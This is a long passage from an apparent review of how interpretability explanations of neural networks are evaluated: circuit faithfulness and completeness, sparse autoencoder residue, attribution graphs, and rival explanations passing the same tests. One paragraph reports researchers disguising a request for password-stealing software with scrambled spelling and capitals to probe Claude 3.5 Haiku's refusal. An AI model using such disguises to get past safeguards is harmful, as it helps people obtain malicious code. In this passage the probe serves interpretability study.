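On GPT-2's indirect object task, random circuits had a distance of 0.75, while several methods achieved 0.02 or 0.03. On hard school science questions with the larger Llama 3.1, the best distance was 0.18, compared with 0.74 for random circuits. Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known circuit and measured how well each method ranked the true connections above the others. A perfect ranking scores 1 and chance gives about 0.5. The best method scored 0.81. A method that swaps the activity of each connection in turn scored 0.28, although it had one of the best distances on GPT-2. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this method had too few examples, and that testing connections separately misses their combined effects.

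*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a later competition on the benchmark. Combining several methods worked well, and so did discarding components whose effect on the behaviour was unstable.

A circuit can have a good distance and still be incomplete. If components A and B are interchangeable, a circuit with only A reaches $f=1$ with fewer connections than a circuit with both, so a method that leaves out the backup, B, gets a better score. To detect the omission, the benchmark would need a test that removes A from both the circuit and the network.

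In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to make small circuits more trustworthy by training transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then pruned the networks by learning which parts they could fix at their average activity while keeping performance above a set standard. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary networks that predicted text equally well.

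One circuit determines whether a single or a double quotation mark closes a piece of text. It has 12 nodes, mostly single neurons or channels, and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head later finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the text. The 12 nodes have only 4,096 subsets, so a researcher could test the circuit for completeness using every subset.

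Gao and colleagues checked that their circuits were sufficient, by ablating everything else, and necessary, by ablating only the circuit. The necessity check is the case of circuit completeness where $K$ is the entire circuit, and it can miss a backup. Suppose the behaviour needs a head S together with either A or B. The circuit {S, A} is sufficient. Removing S and A leaves only B, which can't work without S, so the circuit also seems necessary. Only removing A alone reveals that B is missing from the circuit. The indirect object circuit has a similar structure, in which the duplicate token heads correspond to S, the name movers to A, and their backups to B.

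The best evidence for these circuits comes from testing predictions based on them. In another task, the network has to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another. Gao and colleagues concluded that it averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. If so, a very long list should dilute the signal and make the network close too few brackets, and a stray open bracket in an earlier comment should make it close too many. The unpruned network made both errors. The dilution also affected ordinary networks of similar ability.

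Gao and colleagues call replacing activity with averages an imperfect measure of faithfulness, and think full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) gives reasons for caution. Drori trained similar networks on simple stories and mostly confirmed that sparse networks give smaller circuits. But the same pruning procedure also found a circuit for a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95 per cent accuracy, compared with about 10 for the sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she".

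The pruning procedure had therefore constructed a behaviour that the network did not have. With thousands of parts to choose from, a search can find a few that happen to give the required answer once everything else is removed. Rescaling makes this easier. The network adjusts its activity to a standard size before producing an answer, which amplifies what is left when pruning has removed most of the activity. When Drori kept the scaling at the values it had in the whole network, the circuits needed many more nodes to perform as well.

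In another experiment, Drori pruned a network on sentences with one male and one female name, where the correct pronoun matched the gender of the first name. A circuit could choose the right pronoun by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. Only the first rule works on sentences with two names of the same gender. The whole network got 81 per cent of these right, so it can't have been relying on the second rule. Yet of the 77 pruning runs that met the performance standard, many produced a circuit that used only the second rule and was almost always wrong on the same-gender sentences.

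Drori mostly set ablated activity to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced it with its average. Drori thinks averages might have given more faithful circuits, but that these would have had about 100 nodes even for choosing between "he" and "she". The results are a reason not to trust a circuit just because it is small and performs well, but they aren't an argument against training sparse networks. They also suggest an easy check for other researchers, which is to run the search on a task the network can't do and see whether it finds a circuit anyway.

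A researcher commenting on Drori's post proposed ablating different subsets of the parts outside the circuit instead of always ablating all of them, which would expose cancelling pairs such as E and G. The subsets could be chosen at random or by an opponent trying to break the circuit. An opponent that could choose a different subset for each input might break even a correct circuit by exploiting noise, so the researcher suggested making it use the same subset for a whole batch.

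A circuit can also omit steps of the computation while including every influence on the answer. Cross-layer transcoders are learned replacements for parts of a network, which researchers use to trace circuits in large language models. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows in a small logical network that these transcoders can turn a computation with several successive steps into a sum of one-step effects. The traced circuit still gives the right outputs, so comparing outputs can't reveal that the intermediate steps are missing.

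### Assumptions that the scores do not test

Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers treat scores like faithfulness as proof of causal claims without stating what else must be true. Lin and Liu call these conditions identification assumptions and name three for experiments that replace a component's activity: the chosen components account for all the causal pathways, the replacement doesn't activate a dormant parallel pathway, and the score captures the behaviour of interest.

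They audited ten papers and found none with a section devoted to such assumptions, though six discussed them in part. In eight, the coder judged that the researchers had wholly or partly used a validation score instead of stating the assumptions. Lin and Liu then extended the audit to 30 papers and again reported no dedicated sections. But the two coders of the larger sample read only titles, abstracts and publication details, which can't show whether a paper contains such a section. They also often disagreed about whether a paper had partly disclosed its assumptions. The smaller audit is better evidence on this point, though only one person coded it and its papers were not a random sample.

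Lin and Liu are also wrong about one of their main examples. They write that Wang and colleagues replaced the activity of 10 heads and never considered parallel pathways. The published circuit has 26 heads, including eight backups that the team found by looking for parallel pathways. Wang and colleagues also tested the circuit for completeness, which checks for missed parallel pathways, and reported that it failed the hardest version of the test.

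Lin and Liu's recommendation holds despite these errors. They ask researchers to say whether a claim is causal, list its assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed. For the indirect object circuit, the claim to test would be that, on these sentence templates, the 26 heads include every head that carries information about the names to the answer, when the MLP blocks are left intact and the activity of removed heads is replaced with average activity from three-name sentences. The greedy search gives evidence against this claim, and the evidence about MLP blocks shows how much of the computation the claim doesn't cover.

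## Measuring what the explanation fails to cover

A circuit can leave out whole parts of a network. An explanation built from learned features can also miss some of the activity inside the parts it covers. For example, a sparse autoencoder rarely reconstructs a layer's activity $\mathbf x$ exactly. Researchers can compute the difference between the activity and its reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf x}$, $\mathbf e=\mathbf x-\hat{\mathbf x}$, for every input, even when they don't know what it contains.

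### Unexplained activity and lost performance

One measure of the residue is the fraction of variance unexplained. It compares the size of the residue with how much the activity varies around its average, $\bar{\mathbf x}$:

$$\mathrm{FVU}=\frac{\mathbb E\,\lVert\mathbf x-\hat{\mathbf x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb E\,\lVert\mathbf x-\bar{\mathbf x}\rVert^2}.$$

Here $\mathbb E$ is the average over many inputs. A perfect reconstruction scores 0, and one that always gives the average activity scores 1.

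The other common measure is behavioural. The experimenter runs the network with $\hat{\mathbf x}$ in place of $\mathbf x$ and records how much worse it predicts text. A language model's loss is the average of $-\ln P$, where $P$ is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. Researchers often report the share of the loss recovered:

$$\frac{L_{\text{ablated}}-L_{\text{reconstructed}}}{L_{\text{ablated}}-L_{\text{original}}}.$$

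Suppose the original loss is 2.0 and the reconstruction raises it to 2.4. If setting the layer's activity to zero gives a loss of 10, the reconstruction recovers 95 per cent. If setting the activity to its average gives a loss of 4, the same reconstruction recovers only 80 per cent. Published studies use both comparisons (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*), so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

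A small reconstruction error can have a large effect on behaviour. For example, a layer might have two units. The first is equally likely to be 10 or −10, and later layers ignore it. The second is equally likely to be 1 or −1, and the network answers "yes" when this unit is positive. The total variance is $100+1=101$.

| Reconstruction | Variance unexplained | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the first unit, sets the second to 0 | 1% | 50% |
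| Keeps the second unit, sets the first to 0 | 99% | 100% |

Something similar happens in trained networks. In 2024, Braun and colleagues found that the direction in which one layer's activity varied most had no functional effect after the first position in a text. An ordinary sparse autoencoder still used 593 features to represent that direction, while one trained to preserve the network's output used two. In 2026, Gurnee and colleagues reported the opposite case, in which a component with only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance in a concept's representation had a large effect. Swapping that component for another concept's put the second concept among the model's five most likely outputs in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped everything else instead. The models in that report are not public, and Shi, Li and colleagues found no replication.

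Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, show that the two measures can rank methods in opposite orders. A transcoder learns to reproduce the output of an MLP block from its input, using a few active features. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared transcoders with the block's own most active neurons, after fitting a linear correction to the neurons' output. The neurons reconstructed the block's output much less accurately, but the network's predictions stayed closer to the original. They conclude that some of what transcoders capture doesn't matter to behaviour. But they fitted the correction partly to match the network's predictions, which may explain some of the neurons' advantage.

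### Whether the residue is noise

Larger autoencoders leave less residue, but by 2024 the trend suggested that some would remain at any size. For one layer of the language model Gemma 2 9B, the fraction unexplained by a dictionary of $n$ features roughly followed

$$\mathrm{FVU}(n)=0.186+2.708\,n^{-0.317}.$$

This gives about 31 per cent for 16,000 features and 22 per cent for a million, and it never falls below 18.6 per cent. That minimum is extrapolated from the sizes tested, and other methods might do better. One suggestion was that the remainder was something like random noise in the network's activity.

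Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) fitted this curve in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* and also tested how much of the residue they could predict. They collected about 247,000 activations from ordinary text and looked for the linear function of the activity, $B\mathbf x+\mathbf c$, that came closest to $\mathbf e$. On held-out activations, it explained between 15 and 72 per cent of the variance in the residue, averaged over its dimensions. A similar function explained 70 to 95 per cent of the variance in the residue's squared length. Larger autoencoders also tended to fail on the same words as smaller ones.

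A missing feature would produce this kind of predictability. In the two-unit example, the reconstruction that omits the second unit leaves the residue $(0,x_2)$, which one can read directly from the activity. Some autoencoders systematically make their reconstructions too small, which would also leave a predictable residue. If that were the cause, the predicted residue should point in nearly the same direction as the activity, but the two directions matched only loosely.

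Predictability alone doesn't rule out noise. If the activity contained random fluctuations that the autoencoder ignored, they would appear in both $\mathbf x$ and $\mathbf e$, and one would still help to predict the other. Engels and colleagues found stronger evidence by splitting the residue into the part they could predict linearly and the rest, and training a new autoencoder on each. The one trained on the predictable part left 54 per cent of its variance unexplained, while the other left 59 per cent and found features that were harder to interpret. Putting either part back into the network reduced the loss roughly in proportion to that part's size, so the network uses both parts, whatever they contain.

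In the middle layers, larger dictionaries at a fixed level of sparsity reduced only the predictable part. The rest stayed about the same size, and a better way of choosing which features to activate hardly changed it. Engels and colleagues infer that the predictable part includes features the autoencoder has not yet learned, while the rest may not be expressible as a sum of feature directions. Some of the rest could also be error that the autoencoder introduces.

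*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) supports the first half of this inference. Autoencoders trained only on clinical text left a smaller residue than general-purpose ones, and less of that residue was linearly predictable. Training on one subject apparently let them learn features that the general-purpose autoencoders had no room for, but the nonlinear part of the residue remained.

### Anthropic's attribution graphs

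*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, March 2025), from researchers at Anthropic, presents a method that includes the residue in the explanation itself. The method starts by building a replacement model, which keeps the network's attention heads but replaces its MLP blocks with learned features. These features come from a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the activity at one layer and contributes to the output of the MLP blocks at that layer and all later ones.

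For an 18-layer research model, their largest transcoder had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active for each token (a word or piece of a word). Its reconstruction error was about 11.5 per cent, but the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on only half of the test prompts, partly because errors at one layer disturb later layers. The test was fairly hard, since it used only prompts where the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence.

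To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model. They record the residue at every layer and position and add it back as a constant. They also freeze the attention patterns (the proportions in which each head takes information from earlier positions) and the factors that rescale the activity at their values from the original run. The local model then gives exactly the original output, but this is not evidence for the explanation, because the added constants guarantee it. The match also holds only for that prompt, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes, since another prompt would need different constants.

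The attribution graph is a diagram of this local model. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the candidate next tokens and the error nodes, which stand for the residue. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activity and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of the connection on this prompt. Adding up the edges into a feature gives its activity before the threshold that decides whether it switches on. An error node has edges going out but none coming in, because the method can't trace what produced it.

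Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph has a path from features for Dallas to features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to favour "Austin". The graph also has a shorter path from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California features instead, the model answered "Sacramento".

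### Pruning and scoring a graph

A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. To prune it, Ameisen and colleagues ignore the signs of the edges and rescale them so that those entering each node add up to 1. If $N$ is the table of rescaled edges, the total influence of each node on every other, along paths of any length, is

$$N+N^2+N^3+\cdots=(I-N)^{-1}-I,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. They keep the nodes responsible for about 80 per cent of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98 per cent of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges.

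Two scores measure how much of a graph runs through features rather than error nodes. As *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines them, the completeness score is the share of each node's input that comes from features or prompt tokens, averaged across nodes with more weight on the influential ones. The replacement score is the share of influence that travels from the prompt to the output entirely through features.

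Suppose the output depends on one feature, which depends on a second, which depends on a token in the prompt. If an error node supplies 20 per cent of the input at each of these three steps, the completeness score is 0.8, but the replacement score is $0.8^3\approx0.51$. If a single feature replaced both, there would be only two steps, so the replacement score would rise to 0.64 while the completeness score stayed at 0.8.

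Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61 for the graph of one example prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", using a cross-layer transcoder, compared with 0.78 and 0.37 using separate transcoders for each layer. Shi, Li and colleagues treat the 0.61 as a general result for the method, but one prompt isn't enough to establish that. They suggest that the replacement scores differ so much because cross-layer features make paths shorter. On another example prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the separate ones.

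Shorter paths aren't always an improvement. On a prompt about Copenhagen, the separate transcoders showed a chain of seven steps through Copenhagen features, and the cross-layer transcoder reduced that chain to features in the first layer. If the original network passes through those seven steps, the cross-layer transcoder's graph misdescribes it despite having the better score, as happened with the small logical network in the previous section.

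The scores also depend on the model and the kind of text. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 for two small open models, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs*, both scores rose as conversations got longer, for reasons still unclear.

Good scores don't guarantee insight. The reconstruction error for Claude 3.5 Haiku was 21.7 per cent, so features covered nearly four fifths of the MLP activity. Yet Lindsey and colleagues write that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried", a share they call hard to quantify precisely. They add that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

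### The attention problem

Frozen attention patterns are one reason for this. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops after "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally", and the graph shows that it does so because "Sally" occurred earlier. The graph omits the interesting part, which is that an attention head attended to "Sally" because the word before it was "Aunt". Similarly, in a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the label B but does not show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

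Neither score reflects this omission. Influence that passes through a frozen attention pattern counts as explained if it starts and ends at features, so a graph could score 1 on both and still miss the main step.

Explaining an attention pattern is harder because it depends on pairs of features. Before converting its scores into proportions, a head compares the activity at two positions by computing $\mathbf x_q^{\top}M\mathbf x_k$, where $M$ is a table of weights. If the activity at each position is a sum of features with strengths $f_i$ and $g_j$ and directions $\mathbf d_i$ and $\mathbf d_j$, the comparison becomes

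$$\sum_i\sum_j f_i\,g_j\;\mathbf d_i^{\top}M\,\mathbf d_j.$$

With 88 active features at each position, this sum has 7,744 terms for one pair of positions in one head. The computation may also be spread over several heads.

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains the network further so that most attention connections disappear, leaving fewer heads and positions to examine. In ten graphs from GPT-2, accounting for 90 per cent of the influence carried by attention took 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads than in the ordinary model. This makes it easier to see which heads carry an influence, but researchers still have to find out what made those heads attend to those positions. The explanation also describes the retrained network, and the original may work differently.

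Other follow-up work has mostly extended the method while leaving attention frozen. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) provides an open library tested on models of up to 14 billion parameters, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) traces graphs in a model that also takes images. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses the graph to explain how strongly the network's activity points in the direction of a chosen concept, rather than the choice of a token.

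### A sketch with measured gaps

An attribution graph is a mechanism sketch by Craver's standard, because its error nodes are explicit placeholders. The graph also includes a measure of how much each error node influences the output, which few sketches in biology offer for their placeholders. A neuroscientist who writes "retrieval" in a box usually can't say how much of the behaviour depends on the details the box leaves out.

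But the error nodes mark only one kind of gap. Researchers label features by looking at text that activates them, and a label can act as a filler term. While studying how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds, Ameisen and colleagues took one feature to represent a sum ending in 5, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. The graph's scores would be the same with either label.

A graph normally includes only active features, so it also misses features that matter because they are inactive. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that lead it to say it can't answer, and recognising a famous name suppresses them. Their inactivity helps explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan. The researchers found these features by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

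Error nodes also miss cases where the features reproduce the right activity by the wrong route, because the reconstruction then has no error. Experiments on the original network can detect these cases. Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the influence the graphs predicted and the effect on later features. When they altered activity in both the local replacement model and the original, the two responded similarly one layer later, but the differences grew over further layers. The graphs are therefore better evidence about neighbouring steps than about long chains of steps.

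Pruned features, by contrast, are ones that researchers have but choose not to show, so leaving them out is an abstraction if they don't matter to the question. A pruned graph's scores still count pruned nodes as errors. For one prompt about an acronym, the default graph had 55 nodes and a completeness score of 0.70, while a larger version had 236 nodes and a score of 0.87. More than half of the default graph's shortfall from 1 therefore came from pruning.

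The published diagrams are simpler still, because the researchers group similar features by hand and leave out those they consider "boring". They chose not to score these diagrams. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) scores simplified graphs by counting only the influence that passes through grouped features, which at least shows how much the simplification removes.

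### Three kinds of omission

A single percentage can't distinguish omitted details that are irrelevant from ones that matter slightly, or from ones that matter greatly but seldom. Suppose a layer's activity has a total variance of 100, and the network usually prefers the right answer by a margin of 3.5. Each of the following omissions leaves about 1 per cent of the variance unexplained:

| Omitted activity | Effect of omitting it |
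|---|---|
| 1 or −1 at random, ignored by later layers | None |
| 1 or −1 on every input, each shifting the margin by 0.1 | Margin slightly wrong, answer still right |
| About 32 on one input in 1,000, otherwise 0 | Wrong answer on that input |

An explanation can leave out irrelevant detail, and counting that as a failure makes the explanation look worse than it is. Whether a detail is irrelevant depends on the contrast being explained. In the graph for 36 + 59, many features indicate only that the prompt is about arithmetic. They help explain why the model answers with a number rather than a word, but not why it answers 95 rather than 96. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) builds the contrast into its method by tracing only how a model's computation differs from its base model's. The graph omits everything the two models share, which isn't a gap in an explanation of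 how they differ.

A small but relevant detail belongs in a complete explanation, although someone who only wants to know why the network chose one answer may reasonably leave it out. Small omissions can add up, however. Forty omissions that each removed 0.1 from the margin would turn a preference of 3.5 for the right answer into a preference of 0.5 for the wrong one. Researchers therefore need to test the omitted parts together as well as separately.

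Average loss is least sensitive to details that matter only on rare inputs. If omitting such a detail raises the loss by 5 on one input in 1,000, the average loss rises by 0.005. Learned dictionaries may be especially likely to miss these details. Shi, Li and colleagues describe tests on artificial data in which dictionaries recovered frequent features better than rare ones. A method can also preserve average behaviour well but lack separate units for rare things. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for detectors of 1,500 two-word phrases. Neurons had preserved the network's predictions better than transcoder features, but the best neuron almost never responded most strongly to the phrase itself, while the best transcoder feature did in 75.6 per cent of cases.

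Ameisen and colleagues describe an unusual input on which their method failed. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to write password-stealing software, disguising the request with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what in the request had led to the refusal. The gap was obvious in the graph for that prompt, but an average over ordinary text would have hidden it, so finding it required trying a prompt of that kind.

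## When several different explanations pass the same tests

Even when an explanation leaves almost nothing unexplained, other explanations may pass the same tests. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) cite two teams whose papers from 2023 and 2024 explained the same model on the same task. Both explanations seemed valid, but their proposed mechanisms were inconsistent with each other.

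### Counting every explanation of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether researchers' usual tests single out one explanation. They trained networks small enough for a computer to check huge numbers of candidate explanations. Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units and one output. It computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1.

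A circuit-first search ran every possible sub-network on its own and kept those that made no errors. It then looked for a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to fit each unit's activity. An algorithm-first search started with a logical formula for XOR, such as "A or B, but not both". It tried to match each step to some of the network's units and kept the matches with perfect interchange intervention accuracy.

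The circuit-first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 explanations of one tiny network. The algorithm-first search tested only two formulas and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they have the same aim and simplify in the same way, but give different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different units. By that definition, most of these explanations are incompatible.

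Explanations can differ because they draw the line between "on" and "off" in different places. A unit that adds its two binary inputs has an activity of 0, 1 or 2. If an activity of 1 counts as on, the unit is an OR gate, but if only 2 counts, it is an AND gate.

Méloux and colleagues repeated the searches on networks with two to five units in each hidden layer. The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. These medians exclude networks where they found no explanations. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one match to an algorithm. The true circuit-first totals are higher, because the researchers tested only circuits that left out more than 30 per cent of the network.

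Changing how the networks were trained did not solve the problem. Networks that learned several gates at once had fewer explanations, though the decline stopped at about four gates. Training to a very low error slightly reduced the number of algorithms that fitted. Adding noise to the inputs cut the average number of circuits from 52.3 to 28.6, but each circuit had so many more interpretations that the average total rose from 107,000 to 285,000.

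They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 circuits. Joining any of these to the untouched earlier layers gives a circuit for the whole network, so the whole network has at least 3,209 circuits.

Nobody can run such a search on an entire language model, but *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with few connections in common can be faithful to the same behaviour. This is partly because there are so many possible circuits. Suppose that 20 connections each add between 0 and 1 to the margin for the right answer. They form over a million subsets, whose totals all lie between 0 and 20, so more than 500 subsets must have totals within 0.01 of each other. A circuit can also give the same answer as the network without matching its margin exactly. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique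 and Transferable?* (2026) examines every subset of selected groups of neurons in trained language models and finds that alternative circuits were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

An algorithm-first search needs a map between the network's activity and the algorithm's variables. Distributed alignment search normally allows only linear maps, such as rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task matches any network that meets five conditions:

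- One could list all the possible inputs, as one could with texts.
- No two inputs produce the same activity in any layer.
- In every layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, with a unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

If every input produces its own pattern of activity, a complicated enough map can work like a lookup table. It links each pattern to an input, and each input to the value that the algorithm's variable should have. When an experimenter changes that variable, the map supplies a pattern that leads to the output the algorithm predicts. The match is therefore no evidence of how the network normally computes its answer. The proof does not apply to Network B, which divided $x_2$ equally between its hidden units, because different inputs can give those units the same activity.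 Large language models are much better able to give each input its own pattern. Sutter and colleagues prove that randomly initialised transformers almost surely do so, ignoring the limited precision of computer arithmetic.

Their experiments went beyond the theorem by including networks that can't do the task. They used the indirect object task and Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person mentioned. Only the two larger models learned the task. But with non-linear maps, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100 per cent on randomly initialised models of every size.

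A non-linear map fitted the largest model almost perfectly throughout training, even though the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. Linear maps fitted better as the model improved, which suggests that their fit reflected something the model had learned. But they were sometimes more accurate on the task than the model itself, so a linear map may also supply part of the answer.

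### Restricting the map and trying new inputs

Allowing only linear maps blocks the proof, but it would be arbitrary without a reason to think networks store the relevant information linearly. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case. Researchers who have such a reason can use linear maps, while others have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity.

Another way to check an explanation is to test it on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear map on sentences with one set of names, and its accuracy was low on sentences with other names. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that a map learned from a sample of inputs will work on others.

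Geiger, Harding and Icard base their reply on this point. They regard the theorem as a stronger version of Putnam and Searle's argument, and they partly welcome it because the proof describes how to control a network in the algorithm's terms. But their reservation about the contrived circuit for comparing shapes also applies here, since such a map gives little reason to expect the algorithm to hold for new inputs. They think the algorithm is more likely to hold when its variables correspond to patterns the network already uses.

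Their reply is convincing against maps that work like lookup tables, but less so against the explanations that Méloux and colleagues counted. XOR has only four possible inputs, so there are no new ones to try, and many of those explanations refer to single units rather than elaborate maps.

### Comparing networks without choosing an explanation

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a way to tell whether two networks share an interpretation without first specifying that interpretation. It treats two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. This compares the sets of networks that implement each interpretation, so nobody has to pick out one circuit or formula as correct.

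To apply the principle, they make variants of each network by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the interpretation unchanged. They then check whether a network's internal activity is more like that of its own variant or that of the other network. Two sets of activity count as similar if a linear map can turn one into the other with little error. If $p$ is the share of comparisons in which the network's own variant is closer, the score is

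$$1-|2p-1|.$$

The score is 0 when a network's own variant is always closer ($p=1$) and 1 when it is closer half the time.

Sun and Toneva checked this measure on transformers that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote four procedures that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 transformers for each. Networks that followed the same procedure scored high. Scores averaged 0.43 among the sorting procedures but 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the measure also detects partial similarity. On the indirect object task, GPT-2 and Pythia models scored 0.13 against each other but averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This agrees with earlier findings that the families use different circuits.

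In these language models, researchers still have to find a circuit before they can use the method. If the circuit leaves out a relevant part, altering that part may change the interpretation. The method also has to restrict which maps are allowed, since otherwise almost any network could count as implementing almost any algorithm. A high score might allow researchers to study a small model instead of a large one, but they would still have to explain the small one.

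### Choosing by simplicity and other virtues

One reason to prefer an explanation is that it is simpler than its rivals. Description length makes this precise by measuring how long a message would have to be to convey the network's behaviour. The message contains the explanation, followed by corrections wherever the explanation is wrong:

$$L_{\text{total}}=L(\text{explanation})+L(\text{behaviour}\mid\text{explanation}).$$

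Suppose a task has 1,000 possible inputs and yes-or-no answers. Account X takes 100 bits to state and is wrong about 30 inputs. Identifying each of these inputs takes about 10 bits, so the total is about 400 bits. Account Y takes 350 bits to state and is wrong about two inputs, for a total of about 370 bits, so Y is better.

Gauderis and colleagues propose taking the shortest explanation within a set limit on error, which keeps the two terms separate. This is possible because researchers can know a network exactly, without the noise of ordinary data. With a limit of 5 per cent, they would choose X. Gauderis and colleagues also require an explanation to describe each part in enough detail for someone to reconstruct what that part does. Otherwise, "it computes XOR" might be the shortest explanation of the XOR network.

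Different measures of simplicity can favour different explanations. In the earlier example of three colours and three shapes, a dictionary of nine combinations is simpler than one of six separate features if we count active features, because it needs only one at a time instead of two. But choosing one of nine combinations takes as many bits as choosing a colour and a shape ($\log_2 9 = 2\log_2 3 \approx 3.2$), and the dictionary of six is itself shorter to describe, so it has the shorter total description length. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that using description length for sparse autoencoders avoided unwanted feature splitting and gave a principled way to choose the dictionary's size.

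Simplicity is one of the "explanatory virtues" that Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect from several traditions in the philosophy of science. They consider these virtues signs that an explanation is true. Besides simplicity, the main ones are:

| Virtue | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The explanation fits the observations it was meant to explain |
| Fruitfulness | It also predicts new observations or helps with other tasks |
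| Unification | It connects observations that would otherwise seem unrelated |
| Prior probability | It is likely given what researchers already know |
| Being hard to vary | Small changes make it fit worse or become more complicated |
| Lawfulness | It appeals to general principles about networks |

They give most of these virtues a mathematical definition. For example, suppose an explanation gives each of two observations a probability of one half, but implies that they occur together or not at all. The probability of both is then one half, twice the one quarter it would be if they were independent, so the explanation gains $\log_2 2=1$ bit for connecting them.

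Ayonrinde and Jaburi also rate four methods. Clustering, which groups similar inputs or patterns of activity, does worst because it doesn't describe a causal mechanism. Sparse autoencoders are accurate and testable, but some of their features may have little effect on the output, so changing those features might not make the explanation fit worse. Circuits do well on accuracy, testability and causal detail, but poorly on unification and lawfulness, because researchers usually explain each task separately.

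Compact proofs are the best method, in which researchers use an explanation to prove that a network's accuracy is at least some value. They judge the explanation by how high that value is and how little computation the proof takes. For example, testing a network on every pair of whole numbers below 1,000 takes a million runs. If researchers can first prove that the output depends only on the sum of the two numbers, they have just 1,999 cases to check. But nobody yet knows how to get informative proofs of this kind for much larger models.

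These ratings apply to methods, so we can't use them to choose between two circuits that the same method produced. Applying the virtues directly to rival explanations helps, but more than one explanation may remain. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity could not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to dismiss an entirely different explanation.

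It is also unclear how far simplicity indicates truth. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite evidence that networks tend to learn compressed solutions, which gives some reason to expect simple explanations to be true. But the simplest faithful circuit for the indirect object task in GPT-2 leaves out the network's backup heads. Usefulness is an even weaker guide, because an explanation may be good enough to predict or steer a network's output even if it misdescribes how the network works.

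### Telling compatible accounts from contradictory ones

Before choosing between two explanations, a researcher should check whether they disagree by working out what each predicts for the same change to the network. That change should be described in terms of the activity of particular units. Otherwise, a flexible map between each explanation and the network could allow the two to be tested on different interventions. If the predictions never differ, the explanations are compatible. If they differ for some change, the researcher can make that change and find that at least one explanation is false.

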